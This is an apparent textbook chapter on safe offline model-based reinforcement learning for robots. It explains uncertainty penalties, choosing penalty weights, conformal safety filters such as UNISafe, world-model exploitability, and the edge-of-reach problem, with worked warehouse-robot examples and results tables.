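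One remedy is to delete the harmful records, which Li and colleagues tried on 16 simulated driving and navigation tasks. They removed every transition with a safety cost and trained ATAC on the rest, without giving it the costs. The agent stayed within the cost limit on 9 tasks, compared with 7 for the best specialized safety method chosen for each task. On the four tasks that involved moving in a circle, however, ATAC's costs were 2.8 to 6 times the limit. Filtering also works only for labeled harms. If the robot scraped the same shelf on all 400 recorded drives and nobody noticed, a penalty on uncertainty alone would keep the robot scraping it.

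## Setting cut-offs and penalty weights

Every way of penalizing uncertainty requires someone to choose a number, and that number can matter as much as the formula. In the example with five models and two routes, changing either the cut-off or the penalty weight changed the robot's choice. The weights from the proofs are so severe that researchers usually choose their own by trial and error.

### The same robots at different weights

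In *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained walking policies for a four-legged robot and a humanoid entirely inside a learned world model. The model had five output networks, and the variance of their predictions was the uncertainty estimate $u$. At each step of a 100-step rollout, the policy received the task reward minus $\lambda u$. They trained policies with different weights $\lambda$ and then tested them outside the world model.

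| Weight $\lambda$ | Inside the world model | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | High rewards | Unstable walking, collisions or failure to walk at all |
| 1.0 | Steadily rising rewards, with uncertainty under control | Stable walking |
| 2.0 or more | Only familiar, low-uncertainty behavior | Standing in place or small, ineffective movements |

Tests on the physical robots at weights of 0.2, 1.0 and 2.0 followed the same pattern.

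The useful range of penalty weights was narrow. Policies exploited the world model at a weight of 0.5 and barely moved at 2.0. Choosing the weight by rewards inside the model would also have led to the wrong choice, because policies with small penalty weights earned high rewards there by exploiting its errors. Someone choosing a weight therefore needs a test that doesn't rely on the same model.

A penalty weight that works for one robot may not work for another, because its effect depends on the scale of the ensemble's variance. Suppose an ensemble predicts how far a rack will tilt, and an engineer switches the units from degrees to radians. One radian is about 57 degrees, so the variance shrinks by a factor of about 3,300, and a weight of 1.0 would have to become about 3,300 to have the same effect. Retraining the ensemble can also change the scale, because networks trained more similarly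 disagree less.

### What a penalty weight has to express

The weight in an impact penalty converts units of impact into units of reward, and so determines how much impact is acceptable for a given reward. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) suggest treating the weight as an implicit limit on impact. If a designer wants the most reward possible without exceeding a certain impact, the right weight makes a penalized agent behave like an agent with that limit. People often find the limit easier to state than the weight.

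Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed capping the task reward but not the impact, a safeguard that needs less tuning. Without the cap, a large enough reward could outweigh any amount of damage. If doing nothing scores zero, an agent with a capped reward never chooses a plan whose predicted impact exceeds the cap divided by the weight. For example, if no delivery can earn more than 100 points and a fallen rack has an impact of 500, any weight above 0.2 stops the robot from choosing a plan that it predicts will topple the rack. The cap doesn't prevent a fall that the model fails to predict.

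Designers often start with a penalty weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent performs its task. Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction can take the agent from inaction to unsafe behavior. They cite Armstrong and Levinstein's point that the range of useful weights can be very small and hard to find safely.

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose the impact measure counts harmless changes, such as moved pallets, along with fallen racks.

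| Plan | Reward | Impact | Score at weight 2.5 | Score at weight 1.75 | Score at weight 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful route | 60 | 30 | −15 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| Shortcut that topples the rack | 75 | 40 | −25 | 5 | 25 |

The robot takes the careful route only at weights between 1.5 and 2. A designer who starts at 5 and keeps halving the weight goes from 2.5, where the robot stays put, to 1.25, where it topples the rack. Smaller steps would find the useful range. But if the careful route had an impact of 35 instead of 30, no weight would make the robot take it. The robot would stay put at any weight above 1.875 and take the shortcut at any weight below that.

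If no weight produces acceptable behavior, the designer needs a better impact measure. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller earns reward for production and pays a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. If the reaction that produces the least waste produces toxic waste, a high weight shuts the plant down and a low one allows the toxic reaction. No weight makes the controller prefer a reaction that produces more waste but is harmless. Lindner and colleagues expect similar trouble in chaotic environments, where almost any action eventually changes a great deal. A weight high enough to prevent harmful changes there would stop the agent from acting at all.

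### A toy car that jumps out of danger

A designer who uses a hard cut-off on uncertainty instead of a penalty weight must still choose the cut-off's value. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes UNISafe, a method that calculates the cut-off from data.

The simplest test uses a simulated toy car that drives at constant speed and can only steer, with a world model learned from images. One illustration has two danger zones, and the training data include no examples of the car entering one of them. When the model predicts a drive into that zone, the car suddenly appears in a safe place outside it. A planner that relied on this prediction would treat the zone as harmless.

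UNISafe is a *safety filter*, a program that checks each action proposed by another controller and replaces it if necessary. To do this, it estimates how safe each state is:

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; \max_a V(s_a)\Big\}.$$

Here $\ell(s)$ is the current safety margin, which is negative in a danger zone, and $s_a$ is the state that follows action $a$. $V$ is the smallest margin along the best available path. Suppose the car can turn left, with margins of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 along the way, or right, with margins of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.9. The smallest margin is 0.1 on the left path and −0.2 on the right, so $V$ is 0.1. Adding up the margins would rank the right path higher, because its large final margin would outweigh the negative one in the middle. If $V$ is negative, the model predicts that the car can no longer avoid danger.

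The filter adds uncertainty to this calculation as follows:

1. An ensemble predicts the next state from the current state and the proposed action. It has ten networks for the car and five for the robot arm in the later tests.
2. The filter measures the spread of the ensemble's combined prediction and subtracts the average spread of the individual predictions. This is meant to remove uncertainty due to chance and leave only disagreement.
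3. If the disagreement exceeds the cut-off, the filter counts the result as a danger zone, much as MOReL's hard stop does in planning.
4. Before the robot operates, the researchers train a backup policy inside the world model to keep $V$ as high as possible. It learns to avoid both known dangers and situations where the ensemble disagrees.
5. During operation, the filter allows the proposed action if the predicted $V$ is high enough, and otherwise carries out the backup action. If the ensemble disagrees too much about the backup action as well, the robot halts so that a person can take over.

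The uncertainty estimate has to depend on the action as well as the predicted state. The car's imaginary jump ends in a familiar place, so checking only the predicted state would reveal nothing unusual.

### Conformal prediction from scratch

Conformal prediction sets a cut-off by ranking scores. Suppose the warehouse robot's designer withholds 19 drives on the long route from training and gives each one a score, such as the highest disagreement during the drive. If a 20th drive takes place under the same conditions, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. So if the designer uses the highest of the 19 scores as the cut-off, the new drive has at most a 1 in 20 (5%) chance of exceeding it.

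This works for any model and any kind of score, however poor. It only requires the drives to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 20 is equally likely. With $N$ withheld drives and a permitted false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, the cut-off is the $k$-th smallest score, where

$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(N+1) \rceil.$$

For 100 drives and a rate of 5%, the cut-off is the 96th smallest value. A rate of 1% requires at least 99 drives, because with fewer the formula gives a rank higher than the number of drives.

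Seo and colleagues gave each recording a single score because successive steps within a recording are not exchangeable. They first considered using the highest uncertainty in each recording, but a few noisy values pushed the cut-off so high that it missed too many unfamiliar situations. For the car and a simulated robot arm, they instead used the 95th percentile of the uncertainty in each recording. The resulting guarantee is that, with a probability of at least 95%, a new recording of familiar behavior has at least 95% of its steps below the cut-off. They had 500 withheld recordings for the car and 100 for the simulated arm. For a real arm they had only 30, and they used 90% for both the percentile and the probability.

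These probabilities are averages over all the sets of recordings a designer might have withheld. For a particular set of 30, the share of familiar recordings that pass typically differs from 90% by about 5 percentage points.

### Which mistakes the guarantee limits

The guarantee limits how often the filter flags familiar behavior, but it doesn't ensure that the filter will catch unfamiliar dangers. If the designer replaced the disagreement score with a random number, conformal prediction would still produce a valid cut-off, and at most 5% of familiar drives would exceed it. But a drive into danger would be no more likely to exceed it than any other drive. A real uncertainty estimate can do worse than a random number if it decreases in unfamiliar conditions, as disagreement did when Khan and Šiljak made the floor slippery.

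Raising the cut-off never breaks the guarantee about familiar behavior, because a higher cut-off causes fewer false alarms. A designer could therefore set the cut-off so high that the filter flags almost nothing, and the guarantee would still hold.

Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers only familiar data and that the whole system may still fail, but they say that anything above the cut-off can be reliably classified as unfamiliar. That reliability also depends on how common unfamiliar situations are. If one drive in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the filter catches it, a 5% false-alarm rate still produces about 50 false alarms among the other 999, so only about one alarm in 51 is real.

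The robot has a reason to be careful if the shortcut exceeds a cut-off based on drives along the long route, but the guarantee doesn't ensure that the rack will remain standing if the shortcut stays below it.

### How well the filter worked

In the first full test, the training data consisted of 1,000 recordings in which the toy car never entered the danger zone. The researchers knew the true dynamics, so they could calculate which states were safe and compare the filter's output with that result at three cut-offs.

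| Cut-off | Safe states recognized as safe | Unsafe states recognized as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 lower | 85% | 96% |
| Set by conformal prediction | 93% | 95% |
| 0.3 higher | 98% | 43% |

With the calibrated cut-off, the filter detected nearly all the unsafe states, even though the cut-off was calibrated only on familiar recordings, because disagreement was clearly higher in the danger zone than elsewhere. With the higher cut-off, the filter missed more than half of the unsafe states. A filter that evaluated only the predicted states, without the actions, detected just 56%.

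The next test placed a round obstacle in the middle. The training data included recordings of 1,000 expert drives that avoided it and a varying number of random drives, some of which hit it. With 50 random drives, a filter without an uncertainty estimate misclassified 30% of unsafe states as safe, while UNISafe misclassified only 5%. From 181 difficult starting positions with the car facing the obstacle, UNISafe kept the car safe 82% of the time, compared with 63% for the other filter. Across all of the roughly 10,000 starting positions, the rates were 97% and 98%.

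With 500 random drives, both filters reached 97% accuracy, so the uncertainty estimate helped mainly when the model had seen few accidents. The researchers also switched off the uncertainty penalty outside the central area, since they knew the car was safe there. Otherwise, the filter would have penalized the car for driving away from the obstacle into places the model had no data about. The designer of a warehouse robot usually wouldn't know which unfamiliar places are safe.

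A simulated robot arm then had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, leaving the top block resting on the bottom one. Its world model learned from 3,000 recordings that included successes and failures. Each filter was tested on 1,000 attempts.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
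| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a simpler uncertainty estimate | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate, but the arm still failed in one attempt out of five. The simpler estimate, which doesn't separate chance from ignorance, led to slightly fewer failures, but the arm ran out of time far more often. When the researchers varied the blocks' size, weight and friction, the failure rate was 52% without a filter and 22% with UNISafe.

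They also trained a policy for the original blocks with a gradual penalty on uncertainty, weighted at 0.5. It failed 63% of the time, and adding UNISafe reduced this to 26%. They report results for only that weight, so a different one might have led to fewer failures.

The last test used a real robot arm and a Jenga tower. The arm had to pull out a block and place it on top without toppling the tower. The training data included 720 recordings, 90 of them failures. To test the filters, the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had previously toppled the tower. It fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with a filter based only on recorded failures, even though the researchers had made the second filter stricter for a fair comparison. UNISafe replaced 19% of the actions, and the other filter replaced 8%.

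This is strong evidence that a calibrated cut-off can prevent real accidents. But the arm's training data already contained accidents of the same kind, and the Jenga blocks were always arranged the same way. Only the toy car faced a danger that was missing from the training data.

### Adjusting the weight after each loss

If the right weight is hard to find in advance, the robot can adjust it during operation. Ma and colleagues' method does so after each episode. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, prove a guarantee for a similar rule that holds however inaccurate the model is. If a larger $\lambda$ means more caution, the rule is

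$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \varepsilon),$$

where $\ell_t$ is the loss observed after step $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1, $\varepsilon$ is the target for the average loss, and $\eta$ sets how quickly the weight changes.

With $\eta = 1$ and a target of 1%, a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.99. Each safe step lowers it by 0.01, so 99 safe steps bring it back to where it was. If this pattern repeats, the robot has one loss in every 100 steps.

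The proof adds up all the changes in the weight over $T$ steps, which gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t = \varepsilon + \frac{\lambda_{T+1} - \lambda_1}{\eta T}.$$

Every loss above the target pushes the weight up. If the weight cannot rise forever, the last term shrinks toward zero, and the average loss can't stay above the target. The weight stops rising if there is some cautious setting $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ that keeps the average loss at or below the target once the robot has used it for $K$ steps. Allowing $K$ steps gives the robot time to brake or change direction. The average loss is then at most

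$$\varepsilon + \frac{(\lambda_{\text{safe}} - \lambda_1)/\eta + K}{T}.$$

Unlike ordinary conformal prediction, the bound holds even if the future doesn't resemble the past, but it requires that a safe setting exists and that the robot finds out about each loss. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024), which applies the rule to groups of robots, notes that a robot learns the true outcome only after a delay. If a rack falls a week after the robot bumps it, the robot may have lowered its penalty weight thousands of times by then.

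The rule suits a factory robot that picks items off a conveyor belt. A faster belt delivers more items but causes more failed grasps. In 1,000 simulated runs, Lekeufack and colleagues used the rule to adjust the belt speed, with a target failure rate of 5%. The average failure rate stayed within the target, and the robot did as well as one set from the start to the best speed for that target. Controlling the average makes sense here because failed grasps are frequent and do little harm.

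A second experiment placed a simulated robot in a video of real pedestrians crossing a busy area. The rule adjusted the penalty for coming close to people to meet a target: an average distance of at least 2 meters from the nearest person.

| Planner | Time to goal | Average distance to nearest person | Smallest distance | Collision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.6 s | 4.1 m | 0.16 m | Yes |
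| Adjusted penalty, $\eta = 50$ | 20.0 s | 3.3 m | 0.61 m | Yes |
| Adjusted penalty, $\eta = 100$ | 17.4 s | 3.8 m | 1.14 m | No |
| Adjusted penalty, $\eta = 1{,}000$ | 16.2 s | 3.6 m | 1.27 m | No |
| Large fixed penalty | Never arrived | 6.3 m | 2.27 m | No |

The rule requires choosing $\eta$ instead of a weight, and that choice also matters. With $\eta$ at 50, the penalty rose too slowly when people came near. The results come from a single video, so they can't show which value would work elsewhere.

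All five planners met the target for average distance, including the two that collided with people. The robot spent most of its time far from anyone, which kept the average high despite the moments when it was much too close.

### One disaster can satisfy the average

A robot that makes 10,000 trips can have 100 losses and still meet a target loss rate of 1%. This is acceptable if a loss is a dropped parcel, but even one loss is too many if it is a fire that destroys the warehouse. A robot that caused one such fire in 10,000 trips would still meet the target, because its loss rate would be only 0.01%.

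The bound also allows losses at the start. Suppose the weight starts at 0, the safe setting is 5, $\eta$ is 1 and $K$ is 1. The bound then allows $0.01\,T + 6$ losses in $T$ steps, which is 7 in the first 100. If the first loss is the warehouse fire, the rule raises the weight by 0.99 only after the fire has happened.

A more cautious starting weight only postpones the problem. Every safe step lowers the weight, so a long period without accidents makes the robot less careful until it has one. A target of zero stops the weight from falling, but the weight then rises only after an accident, as with Ma and colleagues' skidding car. The starting weight therefore has to be right, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

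For rare disasters, the designer can use a loss that the robot can measure before any harm occurs. A sensor could measure how far the rack tilts, and the rule could count any tilt above 5 degrees as a loss. The robot would then become more careful after a near miss. This works only if near misses usually come before the disaster. If a bolt snaps without warning, the rack falls before the robot has measured any loss.

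### What a designer can set in advance

Before the robot makes its first trip, the designer can decide how much harm to accept for a given reward. Suppose the shortcut earns 75, the long route earns 60, and a fallen rack subtracts 1,000. If nothing else matters, the shortcut is worthwhile only if the probability of a fall is below $15/1{,}000$, or 1.5%. Setting this threshold requires a judgment about how bad a fall is, but no experience with accidents. At this stage, the designer can also set the cap on reward that Armstrong and Levinstein recommend.

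The designer can also choose a false-alarm rate and calculate the cut-off from familiar drives. At a rate of 5%, the robot would stop unnecessarily on at most one ordinary drive in 20, on average. Whether that is tolerable depends on how long each stop lasts and who has to deal with it.

The weight itself can come from a simulator, as long as the simulator is separate from the world model that the robot plans with. Lindner and colleagues suggest testing in a series of environments that increasingly resemble the real one. Lekeufack and colleagues give a version of their method for this purpose. The designer tries many weights on $n$ test cases and chooses the lowest one at which the average loss is at most

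$$\varepsilon - \frac{1-\varepsilon}{n}.$$

The expected loss in a new case from the same source is then at most $\varepsilon$, as long as raising the weight never increases the loss. Even if no test case produces a loss, the designer needs at least $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ cases, which is 99 for a limit of 1% and 999,999 for a limit of one in a million. The designer also has to know what would have happened in each case at every candidate weight, so the method usually needs a simulator.

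Working out how much disagreement corresponds to a 1.5% chance of a fall requires recorded or simulated falls, as does testing an error estimate against harm. Uneventful drives alone are not enough, however many there are.

Li and colleagues found signs of the same problem when they trained policies for their four-legged robot on a million recorded steps and varied how many came from the real robot. On the physical robot, the policies scored 0.82 with simulated data alone, 0.91 when a fifth of the data was real, and only 0.59 when three-fifths was real. They attribute the decline to a lack of risky behavior, such as failures, in the real recordings. If the warehouse has only careful drives on record, its designer can calculate how often the robot will stop unnecessarily, but cannot measure how often it will fail to stop when it should.

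## Keeping the agent from exploiting errors in the forecasts

A cut-off or penalty weight that suits a single forecast can fail when an agent compares many forecasts and acts on the most favorable one. Suppose the warehouse robot has 100 ways to move a bin to the packing station, each with a true impact of 10. The world model's forecasts are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3. If the robot chooses the action with the lowest forecast, that forecast will be about 2.5 on average, but the action's true impact will still be 10.

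None of the 100 forecasts is biased before the robot chooses. Choosing creates the bias, because the lowest forecast almost always has a large negative error. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and it grows with the number of options:

| Actions compared | Average of the lowest forecast | True impact of the chosen action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 10 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 10 |
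| 1,000 | 0.3 | 10 |

The curse also skews the choice toward untried actions. Suppose 90 of the 100 actions are familiar, and their forecasts have a standard deviation of 1. The other 10 are untried, and their forecasts still have a standard deviation of 3. The lowest forecast then belongs to an untried action about nine times in ten. A robot that searches for low predicted impact will therefore tend to choose actions it has little data about.

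A safety margin has to account for how many actions the agent searches through. If the designer adds two standard deviations to a forecast, the total covers the true impact of a single action about 98% of the time. But among 100 independent forecasts with equal error, there is about a 90% chance that at least one true impact exceeds its total. When that happens in the example, the robot picks such an action, because the lowest forecast is also the worst underestimate. Covering all 100 with 95% confidence takes about 3.3 standard deviations. MOPO's bound avoids this problem only by assuming that the error estimate is high enough for every action at once.

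In practice, some actions have less impact than others, so a low forecast is some evidence of a low impact. If true impacts vary as much as the errors do, about half of an action's apparent advantage is real. An action with a forecast of 2, where the average is 10, would then have an expected impact of 6. The designer can also choose the action with one model and forecast its impact again with another. If the two models' errors are independent, the new forecast in the first example averages 10, the true impact. But models trained on the same records share many errors, so this usually removes only part of the bias.

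### How the planner searches

The search method also matters. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of planning with the same world model. The cross-entropy method samples many action sequences, keeps the best and samples new ones near them. Gradient-based planning repeatedly adjusts all the actions in one sequence in the direction that most improves the predicted result, and requires far fewer rollouts.

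Agrawal and colleagues measured how much farther from the goal each plan ended than the model predicted, using 50 new tasks in a simulated maze. With gradient-based planning, this gap grew as the planner kept optimizing, because the predicted distance to the goal shrank while the true distance did not. The cross-entropy method produced almost no gap. They suspect that the many small adjustments in gradient-based planning lead the plan smoothly into situations the model never saw in training.

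They also tried retraining the model in two ways. First, they ran the planner's action sequences in a simulator and added the true results to the training data, but this did not fix gradient-based planning. Second, they slightly altered the recorded states and actions, in whichever direction most increased the model's error, and trained the model to predict the recorded result anyway. With the second method, gradient-based planning matched or beat the cross-entropy method on a range of tasks in a tenth of the time.

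The successful method could be risky for forecasting side effects because it trains the model to predict the same result for slightly different actions. That prediction is wrong near a tipping point, where bumping a rack slightly harder can make it fall.

### Two models that rank policies differently

A better search method or more training may reduce exploitation, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer et al., 2026) proves that it is almost impossible to rule out. The paper defines exploitation through rankings. With $J$ for true value and $\hat{J}$ for predicted value, as before, the model is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

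$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{J}(\pi') > \hat{J}(\pi).$$

If $\pi$ takes the long route and $\pi'$ takes the shortcut, a robot that relies on the model switches from the better policy to the worse one. The size of the model's errors doesn't matter in this definition. A model that overrates every policy by 50 points is not exploitable because it still ranks them correctly, but an error of a fraction of a point may make a model exploitable if two policies are nearly equal.

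The theorem applies to any set of policies that contains some policy together with every slight variation of its action probabilities. On such a set, a model is exploitable unless its ranking of the policies exactly matches their true ranking. The only other exception is the trivial case where every policy has the same value, either in the model or in reality.

Two rankings can differ without contradicting each other. For example, the model might rate two routes as equal when one is better. The theorem goes beyond the definition by showing that, on a rich set of policies, the differences can't all be ties of this kind, and the rankings must put at least one pair in opposite orders.

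The proof uses small changes to a policy. A policy's true value and predicted value both vary smoothly with its action probabilities, so at every policy each value has a direction in which it rises fastest. If these directions ever differ, some small change raises the predicted value and lowers the true one, and the policies before and after that change form a reversed pair. If the directions are the same everywhere, the two rankings must be identical.

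Restricting the search to sensible policies doesn't avoid the problem. The theorem still holds for the set of all policies within a fixed distance of the best one, and for policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state. It doesn't hold for a short list of fixed policies. If the robot can only choose between two routes, an inaccurate model may rank them correctly, but nobody has found a general condition that guarantees a correct ranking.

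The theorem shows that a reversed pair exists, but not that the reversal matters or that a planner will find it. It also compares the two rankings under one fixed reward function. It therefore covers a fixed penalty for a fallen rack, but not AUP directly, because AUP's penalty changes with the model used to calculate it.

### How far ahead the agent can plan

To separate harmful reversals from negligible ones, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* introduces a tolerance $\varepsilon$. A reversal counts only if the model and reality each prefer their own favorite by more than $\varepsilon$. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, no such reversal is possible as long as the planning horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

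$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the model's largest one-step error, measured as a total variation distance. The formula follows from a bound on how far the model can misjudge any policy. With a horizon of $h$ steps, the misjudgment is at most

$$B = h - \frac{h}{1 + (h-1)\delta}.$$

For a reversal to be larger than $\varepsilon$ on both sides, the errors in judging the two policies must add up to more than $2\varepsilon$. This is impossible if $B$ is at most $\varepsilon$. For example, with 11 steps and an error of 0.01, $B$ is $11 - 11/1.1 = 1$.

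If the designer tolerates reversals worth one step's maximum reward, so that $\varepsilon = 1$, the safe horizon simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$:

| Largest one-step error $\delta$ | Safe horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 steps |
| 0.1 | 4.2 steps |
| 0.01 | 11 steps |
| 0.0001 | 101 steps |

Making the model 100 times as accurate extends the horizon only about ninefold. Turner and colleagues' default discount factor of 0.996 corresponds to a horizon of 250 steps, which requires an error of at most 0.0016%.

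The formula uses the largest error over all states and actions, including untried ones. The 400 drives on the long route may have made the model almost perfect there. But if the model gives the rack a 100% chance of surviving the shortcut when the rack is actually certain to fall, $\delta$ is 1 and the safe horizon is two steps. Forbidding the shortcut removes its error from $\delta$, which is an argument for hard stops like MOReL's. The designer still can't calculate $\delta$ for the remaining actions without knowing the true dynamics.

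The horizon is a worst-case limit. The paper constructs a pair of models that reaches it exactly, but typical pairs may be far from it. In one small example with a horizon of 10 steps, the theorem could only rule out reversals larger than 8.79, while the largest actual reversal was 0.66. In another, the figures were 8.52 and 4.35.

### The edge-of-reach problem

If errors grow with the horizon, short rollouts can limit them. Methods such as MOPO typically simulate only one to five steps from a recorded state. But they don't lower the discount factor, so rewards hundreds of steps away still affect the agent's choices. The agent has to rely on a learned value estimate for the rewards after the rollout ends.

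Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show how this can go wrong even when the model makes no errors. The algorithm improves its value estimates with the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the policy would take there. The update corrects the estimate for $s$ by relying on the estimate for $s'$. This works if $s'$ later gets a correction of its own.

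Suppose the robot's records cover the first 10 meters of an aisle, and every rollout consists of five one-meter steps. Whatever policy it follows, the robot can reach the 15-meter mark only on the last step of a rollout. The algorithm therefore uses that position's value to update the values of earlier positions but never corrects it. If the network initially gives the position a value of 50 and the true value is 0, the estimate stays at 50. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no other rewards, the 14-meter mark then gets a value of 49.5 and the 11-meter mark gets about 48. The robot heads for the 15-meter mark because it has the highest estimated value. More rollouts don't help, since any that reach the mark end there. The error can even grow, because one network estimates all the values, and raising the nearby estimates can also raise the one at the edge.

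Sims and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by replacing the learned world model with the simulator's true dynamics and keeping everything else the same. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so any penalty on uncertainty becomes zero. If model error had been the only problem, the agents should have done at least as well as before. The table gives average D4RL scores over three datasets per robot, where 100 is expert performance. MOBILE was then the leading method with an uncertainty penalty, and RAVL is the remedy that Sims and colleagues propose.

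| Simulated robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

On Walker2d, performance fell from near-expert to almost complete failure when the learned model was replaced with the true dynamics. The results for MOBILE with true dynamics also apply to MOPO, since the two methods follow the same procedure once their penalties are zero.

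Two further findings support the explanation. Without a penalty, value estimates in one Walker2d experiment rose above $10^{10}$. Values that high would require rewards of around $10^8$ per step, but rewards in the model averaged 3.96, the same as in the simulator. The researchers also built a simple world in which an agent moves around a plane, and used rollouts of 10 steps instead of the full 30. The agent improved at first, then began heading for places whose values the algorithm never corrected, and finally ignored the reward. Inserting the correct values at the edge-of-reach states, only 0.4% of all states, solved the problem completely.

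### What a good benchmark score can prove

A penalty on uncertainty can raise an agent's score without detecting the model's errors. Uncertainty tends to be higher far from the recorded data, where edge-of-reach states usually are, so the penalty steers the agent away from those states whether or not the model is wrong about them. Sims and colleagues found correlations of 0.27 to 0.49 between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among value estimates that marks these states. They think edge-of-reach states were the main problem on D4RL, because the learned models there are accurate over short rollouts.

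This weakens one argument for uncertainty penalties. MOPO outperforms the same method without a penalty, so the penalty helps, but possibly for a different reason than its designers intended. A robot with such a penalty could score very well on a benchmark and still fail to detect that its model is wrong about the rack. Comparing the penalty directly with the model's true error, as Lu and colleagues did in 2021, gives stronger evidence. Researchers can also repeat the benchmark with true dynamics, or with a penalty that only measures distance from the data. If the simpler penalty works equally well, the benchmark score is not evidence that the original penalty detects errors.

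RAVL keeps the short rollouts but moves the pessimism from the model to the values. It trains several value networks, usually ten, and updates each one using the lowest of their estimates for the next state:

$$Q^n(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \min_i Q^i(s', a').$$

Training never corrects the estimates at edge-of-reach states, so the networks disagree there and the lowest of their estimates tends to be low. The agent then has no reason to go to those states. Ni and colleagues' method, NEUBAY, uses much longer imagined rollouts instead.

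RAVL doesn't protect an agent from a model that makes wrong predictions with high confidence. Sims and colleagues suggest combining it with an uncertainty penalty where model errors are large. A designer would also need to change RAVL before using it for an impact penalty. If the lowest estimate is 0 both for acting and for waiting, AUP's penalty is 0 and the action looks harmless. The cautious version calculates the difference between acting and waiting within each network and uses the largest difference.

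### Asking people which prediction looks real

Developers can also try to repair the model's errors instead of avoiding them. The usual remedy is to collect new data where the model's forecasts are doubtful, but for the rack that would mean causing the accident. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes showing people two predicted transitions and asking them to pick the more realistic one. People can often recognize an impossible event, such as a robot passing through a wall, even if they could not operate the robot.

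The question has to be about realism, because a person asked which attempt was better might prefer the robot that went through the wall and arrived sooner. For a pair of single steps, the method treats the probability that someone prefers transition A as

$$\frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B},$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities that the world model gives to the two transitions. Suppose the model gives 10% to the robot stopping at a wall and 90% to it passing through. The formula then predicts that only 10% of people will find the stop more realistic. When people do choose the stop, training makes it more probable relative to passing through.

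Learning a world model from scratch this way took about a million comparisons to match what 1,000 recorded transitions could teach. RENEW therefore starts with a trained model and asks mostly about situations where an ensemble disagrees. With 1,600 comparisons, it improved the share of transitions that the model predicted correctly in simulated mazes:

| Maze size | Before repair | Questions chosen at random | RENEW |
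|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

In the box-pushing game Sokoban, random questions made the model less accurate than before, while RENEW's questions improved it.

The method needed no new data from the environment, but the answers came from a program that knew the true dynamics. We don't yet know how well it works with people, who make mistakes and get tired. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also measured the model's accuracy, not whether agents stopped exploiting it. For the warehouse, the harder problem is that people can only correct errors they can recognize. If the bolts are out of sight, a fall and a harmless wobble both look realistic. RENEW also chooses questions based on disagreement between models, so its questions rarely cover errors that all the models share.

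### Starting rollouts near the critical moment

Video world models have made exploitation a practical concern for robot arms. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train a robot's controller inside a video model that generates what the camera would see. Sometimes the video shows a successful grasp when the real gripper would miss. The researchers call this a hallucination, and a controller rewarded for hallucinated successes learns to produce more of them.

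One of the researchers' remedies is to start some rollouts from images recorded just before the point where the controller typically fails. The model then has to predict only the decisive part of the task, instead of a long approach during which errors build up. They also update the world model once during training. As the controller improves, its actions become less like those in the model's training data, so they run the new controller in the real environment and retrain the model on the results.

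The parts were tested separately on two groups of simulated manipulation tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, with the simulator serving as the real environment.

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Controller before training in the world model | 50.0% |
| World model trained on 1,500 recordings of the old controller | 75.8% |
| World model trained on 2,500 recordings of the old controller | 77.5% |
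| 1,500 recordings of the old controller and 1,000 of the new one, with every rollout starting at the beginning | 79.7% |
| Same recordings, with some rollouts starting near critical moments | 82.5% |

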